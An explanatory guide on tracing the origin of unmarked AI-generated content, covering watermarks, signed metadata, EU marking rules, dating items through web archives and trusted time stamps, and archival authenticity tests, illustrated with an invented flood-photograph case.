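# Establishing the origin of unmarked AI-generated content after the fact

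## What unmarked content is and what can be asked about its origin

Unmarked AI-generated content is text, imagery, audio or video that was made by a generative model (software, such as a chatbot or an image maker, that produces new material on request) and carries no readable record of that origin. AI-generated content is common. By one estimate, about a quarter of the web pages open to a crawler contain AI-written text. Archivists, courts, investigators and historians who later rely on an unmarked item must work out where it came from using whatever evidence survives. Four terms that everyday speech tends to confuse help to describe that work clearly.

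### Four terms and one photograph

Suppose that in June 2026 someone emails a town archive a photograph of the market square under a metre of water. The sender writes that their late uncle took it on a phone during the flood of June 2016.

The photograph's provenance is its history: who or what made it, when, and who has held or changed it since. If the nephew's account is right, the photograph went from the uncle's phone to perhaps a laptop and a family chat group, then to the nephew's inbox and the archive. Authenticity means that the item is what it is claimed to be, here a picture of that square, taken that week by that man. Integrity means that the item has not changed since a stated moment. The archivist can make later changes detectable by computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, on the day the file arrives. If the same code comes out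 in 2046, the file is the one the nephew sent, though it may still be a fake. Attribution means naming the particular model, company or person that made the item.

These questions often have different answers for the same item. A real photograph of a flood is inauthentic if it is presented as showing another town, even though no AI was involved. A chatbot's answer is authentic if it is presented as a chatbot's answer. If a chat app recompresses the flood photograph, the file loses its integrity relative to the original, but it is still a photograph of the flood.

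### How marks work

A watermark is a hidden signal added to content as it is generated, which a matching tool can read back. In an image or a recording, an encoder makes changes too slight to notice, and a decoder recovers them, often as an identifying number, even after moderate alteration. Text has less room for hidden changes, so the signal goes into the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method used for Claude, its AI model. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and at many points two or more words would do equally well ("overcast" or "grey"). Normally a random number determines which one is used, but with the watermark on, a secret key combined with the few preceding words determines it. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check how closely the words in a passage match the choices the key would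 have produced. A dozen matching words are too few to show much, but agreement over several hundred is hard to attribute to chance. The watermark can't affect the choice where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, so factual prose and computer code carry less of the signal.

Signed metadata is stored alongside the content. Under the main standard, C2PA (named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a camera, editing program or AI service attaches a digitally signed record of how the file was made and edited. Anyone can then check whether the record or the file has changed since the signing. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, contrast this with older unsigned fields such as Exif, where cameras store the date and settings of a shot and which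 anybody can rewrite. A date of June 2016 in the Exif fields of the flood photograph would therefore be weak evidence by itself. They also warn that a valid signature doesn't prove the content is true, since readers have reason to believe the record only as far as they trust the signer. The method also needs a file that can hold the record, so it can work for a PDF but not for a paragraph pasted into an email.

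### Why an item has no mark

The most common reason content is unmarked may well be that it was made before the AI company began watermarking. OpenAI began adding an invisible watermark to its images alongside signed metadata only in May 2026. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, so essays Claude wrote in 2024 have no watermark to detect.

Other unmarked items come from open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run them. *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024) describes how a group called Unstable Diffusion used the image model Stable Diffusion with weaker safeguards to make sexual content after the model became openly available in 2022. A person who runs such a model on their own computer also controls every step between the model and the saved file, including any that would add a watermark,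 and no company logs the request.

Other content once had marks that were removed, often unintentionally. A screenshot does not retain signed metadata, and converting a file or uploading it to a social platform can also remove it. Watermarks are harder to remove because they are part of the content itself, but Young and colleagues cite methods that strip them almost completely from images and audio with little loss of quality. Anthropic expects a text watermark to partly survive light editing but not a full rewrite.

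A last group never had a mark because of how the user reached the model. As of October 2026, OpenAI did not watermark ChatGPT text by default outside the European Union, and business customers using its programming interface had to turn watermarking on themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older Claude models that may not mark text reliably if the customer has changed certain settings that govern how the model picks its words, such as temperature.

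A missing mark is therefore poor evidence of human origin, and a mark that is present can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. To discredit the flood photograph, someone could pass it through an AI editor that alters a patch of sky and signs the result as AI-modified. The signature would be valid, but the picture would still show a real flood.

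### Marking rules in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and to make detection possible. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Those that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

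A voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives the technical detail. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, providers that follow the code should use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A third layer is optional, in which the provider keeps a registry of fingerprints or logs of what its system produced. The European Commission (2026) counted 103 organizations that had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

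The signatories have carried this out unevenly. Anthropic marks text worldwide, and by December it listed nineteen supported models, including older ones. Google uses its SynthID watermark on text from the Gemini app and website, Search Engine Journal reported. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) and restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. China and South Korea have labeling laws in force. Starting in January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to preserve provenance data where technically feasible, according to a January 2026 summary by Young and colleagues. That requirement is aimed at the accidental stripping described above and could matter as much as the duty to mark content.

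William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says that content generated before 2 August 2026 needs no retroactive marking. Publishers may have a separate duty to put a visible label on old AI text that they publish now, but only if they know it is AI-generated. A retroactive marking duty would have achieved little, because this kind of watermark has to be added as the model picks its words, and the unmarked copies are scattered across servers, inboxes and hard drives that no AI company controls. Open-weight models will also keep producing unmarked output.

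### Four questions about origin

An archivist who wonders where the flood photograph came from is asking whether a human or a machine made it, which model made it if a machine did, when it was made, and who handled it before it reached the archive.

Each question needs different evidence. Traces in the item itself, such as the characteristic noise of a camera sensor, help to separate a photograph from a generated image. Nine other pictures from the same afternoon, showing the water at plausible heights, would also help a good deal. Identifying the model requires a surviving mark, a company's records, or a comparison with known outputs of the candidate models. To date the picture, the archivist needs evidence from outside the file, because a forger can also forge the date inside it. This could be a newspaper that printed the picture or a trusted time stamp, which independently proves that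 a file with a given hash existed by a given time. To learn who was involved, the archivist needs documents and witnesses, starting with the nephew.

Even an intact mark establishes only part of the content's origin. A Claude watermark in a letter would point to Anthropic's models, but it would not identify the user, because Anthropic puts no personal information into the signal. It also would not show when the letter was written or who forwarded it.

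Answering one question can, however, settle another, sometimes one that is harder to answer directly. Chandra dates the launch of ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a site whose realistic synthetic faces startled the public, to February 2019, and text-to-image models that could produce a convincing flooded square came later. If the archivist finds a copy of the photograph that demonstrably existed in 2016, that rules out a modern image generator without any examination of the pixels, though the photograph could still have been edited or show the flood in the other town. But an oldest surviving copy from 2026 would not show that the photograph is fake, because family pictures that sat on a phone for ten years normally have no earlier copies either.

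### When the answer is "both"

Items are often made partly by a person and partly by a machine, which the question "human or machine?" overlooks. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic content that changes over an item's life. A recent phone may already merge several exposures into one picture and use machine-learning software to remove noise and sharpen edges before the owner sees it. Every such photograph is AI-processed in a loose sense, but calling it "AI-generated" would be silly. Similar software can also invent a reflection or fill in a missing wall, and somewhere between these uses the picture stops being evidence of the scene.

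Text has the same problem, and existing definitions draw the line in different places. The guidelines of the European Commission (2026) exempt systems that assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter what the user put in. According to William Fry, this exempts grammar correction and translation, but summaries must be marked, as must paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure. Claude's watermark instead attaches to whatever words the model chose. A proofread essay contains too few of those words for the watermark to register, which roughly matches the law. In a translation, however, the model chose all the words. A letter that a woman wrote in Polish and had Claude translate into English may therefore carry a strong watermark, although every thought in it is hers and the law does not require a mark. Anthropic concedes that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude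 wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

A verdict of "AI" is therefore seldom enough for archives and courts. They usually also need to know which step a machine performed (translation, noise reduction, extension or composition) and whether that step affects the claim at stake. An image can still support the claim that the water reached the town hall steps after noise reduction, but not if a machine extended the lower half of the frame.

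### Methods and their errors

Investigators have three kinds of method for unmarked items. Archival tests compare an item's form, content and context with those expected of a genuine record of that kind, date and source. Chain-of-custody work reconstructs the documented sequence of people and systems that held the item. Detectors are tools that classify an item as AI-generated or not from its content alone.

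A detector's verdict means little without its sensitivity, the share of synthetic items it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags (specificity, a term common in medicine, is one minus this rate). Either figure alone can mislead. For example, a tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but can't distinguish synthetic items from genuine ones. Since a stricter threshold lowers both figures, developers often fix the false positive rate and report the resulting sensitivity.

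Detection and false positive rates also describe tools that read watermarks, and OpenAI has published some for its text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the tool found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of passages twice as long. Those passages were about psychology, and detection was substantially worse on mathematics texts. Once a quarter of the words had changed, detection fell to 17%. At that rate, the tool would flag about 170 of 1,000 edited watermarked passages and 10 of 1,000 human ones, so a flag is still useful evidence of a watermark. But it would not flag the other 830 watermarked passages or the other 990 human ones, so the absence of a flag does little to distinguish the two.

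## Securing a copy and dating the item

Work on an unmarked item starts with securing a copy, because no one else can check a detector's result if the file it was run on has been lost or altered. The next step is to date the item, since a firm date from before a model existed can rule that model out, whatever the item looks like.

### Saving the evidence

The archivist who received the flood photograph should ask the nephew for the earliest file he can find. The picture in his email may have come through a chat app that shrank it and dropped its camera data. The file on the uncle's phone or in a cloud backup would be better, and the nephew should attach it to an email, because pasting it into the message often reduces its quality. She should also keep his email in its original format, because the headers list the mail servers it passed through.

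A screenshot is a poor substitute for the original because someone can alter the page before capturing it. In an article about AI-generated text, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab shows several screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that the author had first rewritten in the browser. In one, ChatGPT appears to dismiss a question about signed provenance. An expert who examined the pixels would find nothing wrong, because the author altered the page and not the image. If only a screenshot survives, the investigator should keep it and look for the page it shows.

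The archivist next computes a hash of the file, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. She writes the code in the accession register with the date, the method and her name. The register should be out of reach of anyone who could alter the file, since they could also change a code stored next to it. She then makes the original read-only, copies it, checks that the copy gives the same code, and examines only the copy, because ordinary photo software can rewrite a file when someone rotates a picture or adds a tag.

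Saving a web page means saving its text, images, address, and comments, along with other posts by the same account. A 2016 reply praising the photograph may date it better than anything in the file. Most web archives use the WARC format, which stores each part of a page with the server's response to the request for it, and free tools can create these files. The archivist should also ask a public archive to capture the page, so that a copy exists outside her control.

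Before examining anything, she should write down the claim she is testing, such as "The uncle took this photograph on his phone in the market square during the flood of June 2016." The date she needs depends on the wording. A copy from 2018 would not show that the picture dates from the flood, but it would be early enough if the only question is whether AI made it. Writing the claim down also makes it harder to drift towards an easier one as evidence comes in.

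### Earliest and latest possible dates

An item is at least as old as any independent copy of it, and the public can't use a model before its release. So if an independent copy existed before a model was released, that model did not make the item. For example, a text that a web archive captured in June 2024 can't be the work of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. This argument doesn't depend on style or have a false positive rate as a detector does, but it is only reliable if both dates are.

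The model's release date, R, is usually easy to find. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI models recognise AI writing, lists the release dates of 72 text models from July 2024 to November 2026. The dates come from company announcements or, where an announcement gives no day, from the day the model was first listed on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Companies also update models without changing their names. For example, the list has two builds of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 10 September and 17 October 2026. An investigator who doesn't know the build should use the earliest build's date.

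A model's release date isn't quite the earliest date an item could have been made with it, because the company's staff and invited testers have the model before the public does. This makes no difference for nearly all items, but an investigator who suspects someone inside an AI company should allow a margin of some months.

T is harder to establish, and people often infer too much from it. The copy has to contain the disputed part, and it has to be independent, meaning that the person who gains from an early date could not have made or altered it. A folder labelled "2016" on the nephew's laptop doesn't qualify. An early T rules out particular models, but not machines in general or a human forger. A text captured in 2021 can't come from ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, but it could have come from GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, or GPT-3, which it had offered to developers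 since 2020.

When T comes after R, the comparison is inconclusive, and web pages, like family pictures, often leave no early copy. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine, the largest public web archive, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. It found in its own analysis that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the pages that had otherwise vanished. A search there for a page that is gone from the live web would therefore usually find nothing, even if the page was real.

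### Dates printed on the item

Forgers can change the date on an item, and even a respectable publisher can display a misleading one. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a New York Times article that included a passage about choosing death as a way out of debt. The newspaper later replaced the passage without a notice and kept the article's original date, so anyone who trusted the date would have taken the new wording for the original. The change came to light because the Wayback Machine held several earlier versions.

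Dates inside a text mislead machines too. When Claude Opus 5.5 explained its verdicts on texts by human writers, it argued in 9.5% of cases that a date in the text placed it before 2022, and so before chatbots. Desai and colleagues also looked at texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. Claude's accuracy on the prose of these texts was 80.3% overall but 35.4% when it used the date argument, probably because a person can give an old essay to a chatbot for polishing, and the polished version will still mention 2019.

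### Where independent dates come from

Web archives are the most convenient source of dated copies. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, explains how they work. A program called a crawler takes an address from a queue, downloads the page, writes it to a WARC file with the time of capture, and adds any new links to the queue. Some archives, such as the Internet Archive, try to cover the whole web, while others collect only one country's sites or the pages that users submit. The archive's own computers record the time of capture, so a false date on the page doesn't affect it.

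Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has published large crawls of the web since 2008. Anyone can download its raw files, which include a capture time and a hash for each page, so an investigator can check the stored text without relying on an archive's display software. The crawls contain mostly text and few images, so they are better for dating a paragraph than a photograph. They also cover only some of the pages on most sites.

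Legal deposit laws require publishers to give a national library a copy of what they publish. In several countries, including the UK, France and Denmark, the libraries may also collect websites without asking the owners, though readers often have to visit the library to see them. Print is slower to search but very hard to fake afterwards, because a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that holds it. If the local paper printed the flood photograph in June 2016, a single bound volume is enough to show that the photograph is at least that old.

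Online platforms and mail services also keep records, but their quality varies. Since 2010, the number in the address of a post on X, formerly Twitter, has included the time the company's servers created it. Dividing the number by 4,194,304 (2^22) and adding a fixed offset gives that time in milliseconds since 1970. Facebook, by contrast, has let page owners backdate posts. Large mail providers usually attach a digital signature that covers a message's text and attachments. If the uncle emailed the picture to his sister in 2016 and she still has the message, the signature can confirm that his provider sent exactly this file, as long as the provider's old public key is still available. Other records stay with the company until it deletes them or a court orders it to produce them, and these gaps matter later for custody.

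### An invented example: one page, two captures

Suppose the nephew supports his photograph by pointing to a local history society's web page about the 2016 flood. The last of its five paragraphs says that the water reached the third step of the town hall, as it does in the picture. The foot of the page reads "Last updated 14 May 2017". The Wayback Machine has captures from 9 March 2021 and 22 September 2024. The 2021 version has the first four paragraphs and the same "Last updated" line, but doesn't mention the steps.

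The four older paragraphs existed by March 2021, so neither ChatGPT nor any later model wrote them. Somebody added the fifth between the two captures, so the "last updated" line is false. The 2024 capture rules out every model released after it, but not Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released on 23 July 2024, or Qwen2.5-72B, which came out three days before the capture.

None of this shows that a machine wrote the paragraph. A member of the society may have typed it up from a 2016 newspaper, in which case the text is much older than its appearance on the page. More captures would narrow the interval. If a Common Crawl copy from October 2022 already had the paragraph, ChatGPT could not have written it. If a copy from February 2023 lacked it, the paragraph went up after chatbots were widely available, and the archivist should ask the society who wrote it and from what source.

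The dates also affect how strongly the page supports the photograph. The paragraph was online by September 2024 and the nephew wrote in June 2026, so a forger could have read about the third step and asked an image generator to put the water there. The match between the page and the picture would be stronger evidence if the paragraph had never been public.

The archivist should read the stored code of the 2021 capture before relying on the comparison, because a paragraph can be missing from the display if a script failed to load it.

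To measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, Desai and colleagues needed texts that people had certainly written. They used web text from before 2022, but had to exclude some snippets because AI-written summaries had been appended to them. If a detector had correctly flagged one of those summaries, the test would have counted it as an error. Anyone who uses old crawls to calibrate a detector has to check for the same contamination.

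### Trusted time stamps

A web archive dates only what its crawler happened to visit. A trusted time stamp lets anyone fix a date for any file, from that day on. The older of the two common methods relies on a time-stamping authority, a company or public body that signs hashes. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard, usually known as RFC 3161. It works like this:

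1. The archivist's software computes the hash of the photograph and sends it to the authority, usually with a random number. The photograph itself stays in the archive.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash method and that the code has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the code any further.
3. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time, a serial number and the same random number, which shows that the reply is a fresh one. The token doesn't name the archivist.
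4. The software checks the signature and the contents, and the archivist stores the token with the file.

Years later anyone can hash the photograph again, compare the result with the token and check the authority's signature.

The weak point is the authority's secret key, because anyone who steals it can sign tokens with any date they like. Under the standard, users should then stop trusting every token signed with that key. A log of all the authority's tokens may help to separate the real ones from the backdated ones, and so may a token for the same file from another authority. Trust in a signature also runs out over time, and Adams and colleagues recommend stamping old tokens again before it does. An archive that wants to use its 2026 token in 2046 therefore has to plan for renewals.

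The newer method replaces the authority with a public ledger. It uses a hash tree, which lets one published code stand for any number of files. With four files it goes as follows:

1. Compute the hashes of the four files: a, b, c and d.
2. Join a to b and hash the result to get e. Join c to d and hash the result to get f.
3. Join e to f and hash the result to get r, the root of the tree.
4. Publish r somewhere public and dated.

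To prove the age of the first file, its owner needs only that file, b and f. A checker hashes the file to get a, combines a with b to get e, combines e with f, and checks whether the result matches the published root, r. Any change to the file would produce a different root. Each extra step doubles the number of files that one root can cover, so a proof for one file among 10,000 needs 14 steps.

OpenTimestamps, a free service started by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, publishes its roots in transactions on the Bitcoin ledger, which many independent computers copy and check. The transactions in each block form another hash tree, whose root is stored in the block's header beside the time. An unbroken series of hashes therefore links the photograph to a dated header. Todd estimates that this time is accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. According to OpenTimestamps'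 *A timestamping proof standard*, the user's browser computes the hash, so the file stays private here too.

A full proof takes a few hours because the transaction has to enter the ledger first. Until then, the user has a partial proof that depends on one of the project's "calendar" servers to supply the rest. The servers can't forge a date, since the date comes from the ledger, but they can go offline. An archive should therefore download and store the complete proof when it is ready, after which it no longer needs the server.

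The choice between the two methods depends mainly on whom one trusts. In a draft specification for public logs, Fassbender notes that a log's operator can delay entries, backdate them within limits, or show different versions to different auditors, and proposes anchoring such logs in Bitcoin to reduce the problem. Authorities can date a file more precisely, and courts may more readily accept a signed certificate from a known company. An error of a few hours hardly ever affects which models could have made an item. Stamping a file both ways costs little.

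A time stamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not where it came from. A forger can generate a letter and have it stamped today, and in 2036 it will carry a valid ten-year-old stamp. Todd describes a subtler trick with chat logs, in which a person stamps two conflicting versions of a conversation and later produces whichever one suits them. The reader therefore has to ask who could have had a reason to prepare the file by the stamped date.

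A stamp also can't date an item to before the stamp was made, so one that the archivist obtains in June 2026 doesn't help to show that the flood photograph existed in 2016. It does rule out every image generator released after that month, which may be very useful to somebody examining the picture in 2046. It therefore makes sense for archives to stamp what they already hold. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million files in the Internet Archive's collection of books, videos, images and other records, so that not even the archive could change them unnoticed. By the arithmetic above, a proof for one of those files takes about 30 steps.

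### When an archived page misleads

The date at the top of an archived page is when its main text was captured. The pictures may have been captured earlier or later, because the archive shows the copy of each picture captured closest to that date. Aturban and colleagues describe a logo captured about three minutes after the page that contained it, and they note that the gap can be many years. So if the flood photograph appears on a page captured in 2017, the archivist should find the capture date of the image file itself before saying that the picture existed in 2017.

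An investigator can't show that an archived page has stayed the same by hashing it as it appears on screen. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives and hashed the displayed pages 39 times each over 442 days. Of these pages, 88.45% gave more than one hash, and about one in six of those gave a different hash on every visit. The causes were mostly innocent, such as scripts, rewritten links and the archive's own banners. The investigator can instead hash the raw file where the archive offers one, and save her own copy on the day she consults it.

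Someone can also deliberately change how an archived page appears. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner did this to a 2011 capture of reuters.com, and everyone who opened it in the Wayback Machine saw the altered version. The page had originally loaded material from projecthaile.com, a domain that had since lapsed. The researchers bought the domain and served new text and pictures from it, which the archived page loaded from the live web and displayed as if they dated from 2011. The stored data never changed, and the researchers switched the attack off once they had shown that it worked.

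The Internet Archive responded by instructing browsers not to load material from outside the archive and by displaying the capture date of each part of a page. These fixes helped but did not fully solve the problem. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight archives with their own websites. They planted code in a page before the archive captured it, and the code ran again whenever somebody opened the capture. In seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, they could keep changing what visitors saw long after the capture date. They got around the Wayback Machine's protection by building a frame from one of its error pages, which lacked the new instructions. The exception was Archive.Today, which removes all scripts from the pages it saves, but a site owner can still fool it by recognising its crawler and showing it a different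 page. Perma.cc, run by a Harvard library, has since patched its software, and the Internet Archive was discussing remedies with the researchers when they published.

How far a capture can be trusted therefore depends partly on who ran the original site. An attack of the 2025 kind needs the site owner's cooperation at the time of capture, so a page on the website of someone who gains from its contents deserves more suspicion than one on a neutral site. This kind of attack can't have added the words if they are in the page's stored code and not loaded by a script when the page is opened. A copy in another archive is also reassuring if it comes from a separate crawl, since archives sometimes import each other's collections.

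Kirchner and colleagues recount that in October 2024 attackers stole a database of 31 million login credentials from the Internet Archive and defaced its front page. Stealing credentials is very different from altering a stored page, but after a break-in at an archive, any inconvenient capture is easier to dispute. Todd's advice for hacked servers also applies here. A file with a time stamp from before the break-in can be shown to predate it, so only files without one are in doubt.

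A similar dispute arose before the breach. In December 2017 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid apologised for old blog posts about gay people, and a few months later she claimed that someone had fabricated posts on the blog, in its archived copies, or in both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues observe that its case would have been stronger if an independent service had been able to confirm that the captures had not changed. One remedy is LOCKSS, a system described in DSHR's Blog (2017) by the digital preservation specialist David Rosenthal. Libraries hold their own copies, compare them by polling one another and repair any that differ, so an attacker would have to corrupt the copies at many libraries at once.

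### Pages that no archive may save

The supply of dated copies is shrinking while machine-written text spreads. Publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Wayback Machine for training, and many now block its crawlers. By April 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries barred at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Many of these sites belong to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. The New York Times, whose silent edit the archive had recorded, has had a "hard block" since late 2025. In May the journalism research centre Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Some European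 media also restrict it.

Some restrictions hide archived copies without preventing archiving. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) notes that Reddit blocks the main crawler, while the Guardian lets it in but filters its articles out of the public interface. Copies of Guardian articles may therefore exist even when a search finds nothing, and a researcher with a serious reason could ask the archive or the newspaper about them.

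An investigator in 2030 may find no outside copy of an article from one of the blocked sites, and without one she would see no trace of a paragraph added after publication. Legal deposit crawls will preserve some of these articles in countries that have them. Anyone who expects to rely on a page these crawls don't cover should save it, hash it and have it timestamped on the day they first read it.

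## Archival tests of authenticity

Most old letters and photographs have no dated early copy, so archivists often have to judge them on other grounds. They check whether a document has the expected form, whether it fits the procedure that supposedly produced it, and whether other records of the same matter mention it. Archivists developed these tests to catch human forgers, but most work equally well against a forger who uses a chatbot.

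### Valla and Mabillon

Diplomatics is the study of documents by their form. One of its forerunners was the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla, who argued in 1440 that the Donation of Constantine was forged. In this decree, the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over the western half of the empire in the fourth century. Valla noticed that its author used "satraps" for Roman officials, a title foreign to Constantine's court, and mentioned Constantinople before the city had that name. He also argued that such a large gift should have left other evidence, such as papal coins, papal governors or a remark by a historian of the time, and he found none. Valla had a motive, since he worked for Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Naples, but anyone could check his arguments. Historians now date the decree to the eighth or ninth century.

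In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch argued that many early charters of the Benedictine monasteries were false. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with general rules for testing charters. His *De re diplomatica* described how parchment, script, seals, Latin, dates and signatures differed between periods and between the offices that issued charters. To test a doubtful charter, a scholar compares it with undisputed ones from the same office and time. Mabillon advised weighing all the features together, because a careless clerk can put one oddity into a genuine charter and a forger can get any single feature right. Likewise, a single phrase that a chatbot often uses is not enough to show that it wrote a text.

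### What carries over to digital files

Some of Mabillon's evidence was physical. Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before*, gives the example of medieval popes, who usually issued privileges on white, almost transparent parchment and issued executive orders on a yellower kind. A digital file has no parchment, ink or handwriting to examine. It also has no original in the old sense. A mail program stores an email's header, message and attachments separately and puts them together each time someone opens the email, so the reader always sees a new copy.

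Electronic records still carry other evidence of authenticity. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* lists the elements of form an electronic record can have, such as the names of the author and addressee, the date, a description of the matter, the layout and an attestation. Staff who handle a record add details such as a date of receipt or a registration number. A record also normally belongs with others from the same activity, a relationship archivists call the archival bond. For example, a planning objection from 2011 should follow an application and precede a decision.

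Generative AI has weakened some of these kinds of evidence more than others. A model can imitate a council's layout, its greetings and the vocabulary of 2011 in seconds, and it is less likely than the forger Valla exposed to write an anachronism like "satraps". It may still make mistakes, such as naming a department that the council set up in 2014, but a forger who knows the council can correct them. The archival bond is much harder to fake, because a forged objection needs an entry in the council's register, a reply in its outgoing mail and perhaps a mention in the minutes, and the forger doesn't control any of those.

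### The InterPARES requirements

The standard modern list of tests comes from InterPARES, an international research project on preserving trustworthy electronic records, which Duranti directs. Archivists and courts traditionally presume that a record is authentic if an organisation relied on it in its ordinary business. Electronic records are easy to alter without trace, so InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) makes that presumption depend on evidence. There are eight requirements, and they concern the organisation or person that created the records:

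1. **Identity and integrity.** Each record carries the names of its author, writer, sender and addressee, its subject, the dates on which someone made, sent, received and filed it, its link to related records, and a list of attachments. It also shows which office handled it, and any later annotations or technical changes.
2. **Access.** The creator has decided who may create, change, move or destroy records, and enforces this, normally with a log of what each person did.
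3. **Loss and corruption.** The creator makes regular backups, and can rebuild the records after a failure from a backup and the log of later changes.
4. **Ageing technology.** The creator moves records to new storage and new formats before the old ones become unreadable.
5. **Documentary forms.** The creator has settled what kind of document each step of a procedure produces and what it should contain.
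6. **Authentication.** Where the law or the organisation needs a formal declaration that a record is authentic, rules lay down who makes it and how.
7. **Authoritative copy.** If several copies exist, the creator can identify the official one.
8. **Transfer.** When records leave the live system, the documents needed to understand them go too.

The presumption of authenticity grows stronger the more requirements the creator meets, and the more fully. MacNeil chaired the group that wrote the list of requirements. The group also studied real systems and found little consistency in them. Many of the systems never recorded the link between one record and the next, which is now among the best defences against a plausible fake.

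When the presumption of authenticity is weak, the archivist has to verify the record itself. InterPARES suggests comparing it with copies held elsewhere or on backup tapes, looking for it in registers of incoming and outgoing mail, analysing the text, examining the medium, studying system logs, and asking a trusted third party.

None of the eight requirements concerns whether a person or a machine wrote the words. Yeo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice*, notes that AI tools already write the minutes of online meetings and that nobody is obliged to check them. If a council adopts such minutes and files them in the usual way, they are authentic minutes of that council, even if they contain errors. InterPARES can help an archivist show that these are the minutes the council kept, but to learn that a machine wrote them, she would need a note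 from the council, a mark or a detector.

### The archive's own log

Once an item arrives, the archive becomes part of its history and has to document its own actions. The usual framework is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). Space agencies developed this reference model, which is now an international standard. It distinguishes the package a donor submits, the one the archive keeps and the one a reader receives. The archive's package contains the file, its identifier, its history, its relationship to other material, any access restrictions, and a hash or similar check.

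PREMIS, a standard vocabulary for this kind of information, came out of a working group that met from 2003 to 2005, according to Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It describes files, events, the people or software responsible for the events, and rights. The events in the log for the flood photograph might run like this:

- 9 June 2026: the archivist receives the file from the nephew by email and computes its hash.
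- 9 June 2026: a virus scanner, whose name and version she enters, finds nothing.
- 14 March 2038: software converts the picture to a newer format, and the archivist compares the two by eye and keeps both.
- 2 May 2046: software recomputes the hash of the original file, and it matches.

Running an AI detector is also an event, and the archivist should record the tool, its version, the threshold and the score. An entry that only says "checked for AI" will be useless once the tool has changed. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, recommends keeping such information, which she calls paradata, whenever an archive uses AI. Paradata covers the procedure, the tool and the people who ran it. An archive that sharpens old photographs with AI software needs the same kind of entry, because otherwise it creates unmarked synthetic content itself.

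InterPARES sets three requirements for the archive. Unlike the requirements for the creator, all three must be met before the archive can vouch for its copies. The archive must keep records in unbroken, secure custody and copy them without changing their content. It must document each reproduction, including who made it, when, and with what effect. Its catalogue must also describe the changes the records have undergone.

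However, InterPARES has a looser standard of integrity than a hash match. It counts a record as intact if its message is unaltered, so a plain-text copy of an email can pass, while a copy of a map has to keep its colours. A well-made conversion of the flood photograph is good enough for a reader, but it may remove the sensor noise that an image examiner would need in 2046. The archive should therefore keep the original bits even after people stop opening them.

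Signed metadata needs similar care. Duranti notes that a digital signature can't move to a new system along with the record, and that the certificates behind it expire, typically after five years. She proposes verifying the signature when the record arrives and recording the result and date in the metadata. MacNeil's group compared digital signatures to medieval seals, which were also separate from the text. If an archive converts a photograph with C2PA data without first checking the signature and recording the result, it may turn a marked item into an unmarked one.

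### A donated hard disk

Suppose the nephew also gives the archive the hard disk from his uncle's computer. The uncle died in 2025, and the disk holds about 400 of his letters, many to the council about flood defences. He wrote some himself and a chatbot wrote the others, but the archivist doesn't know which are which, or even that a chatbot wrote any of them.

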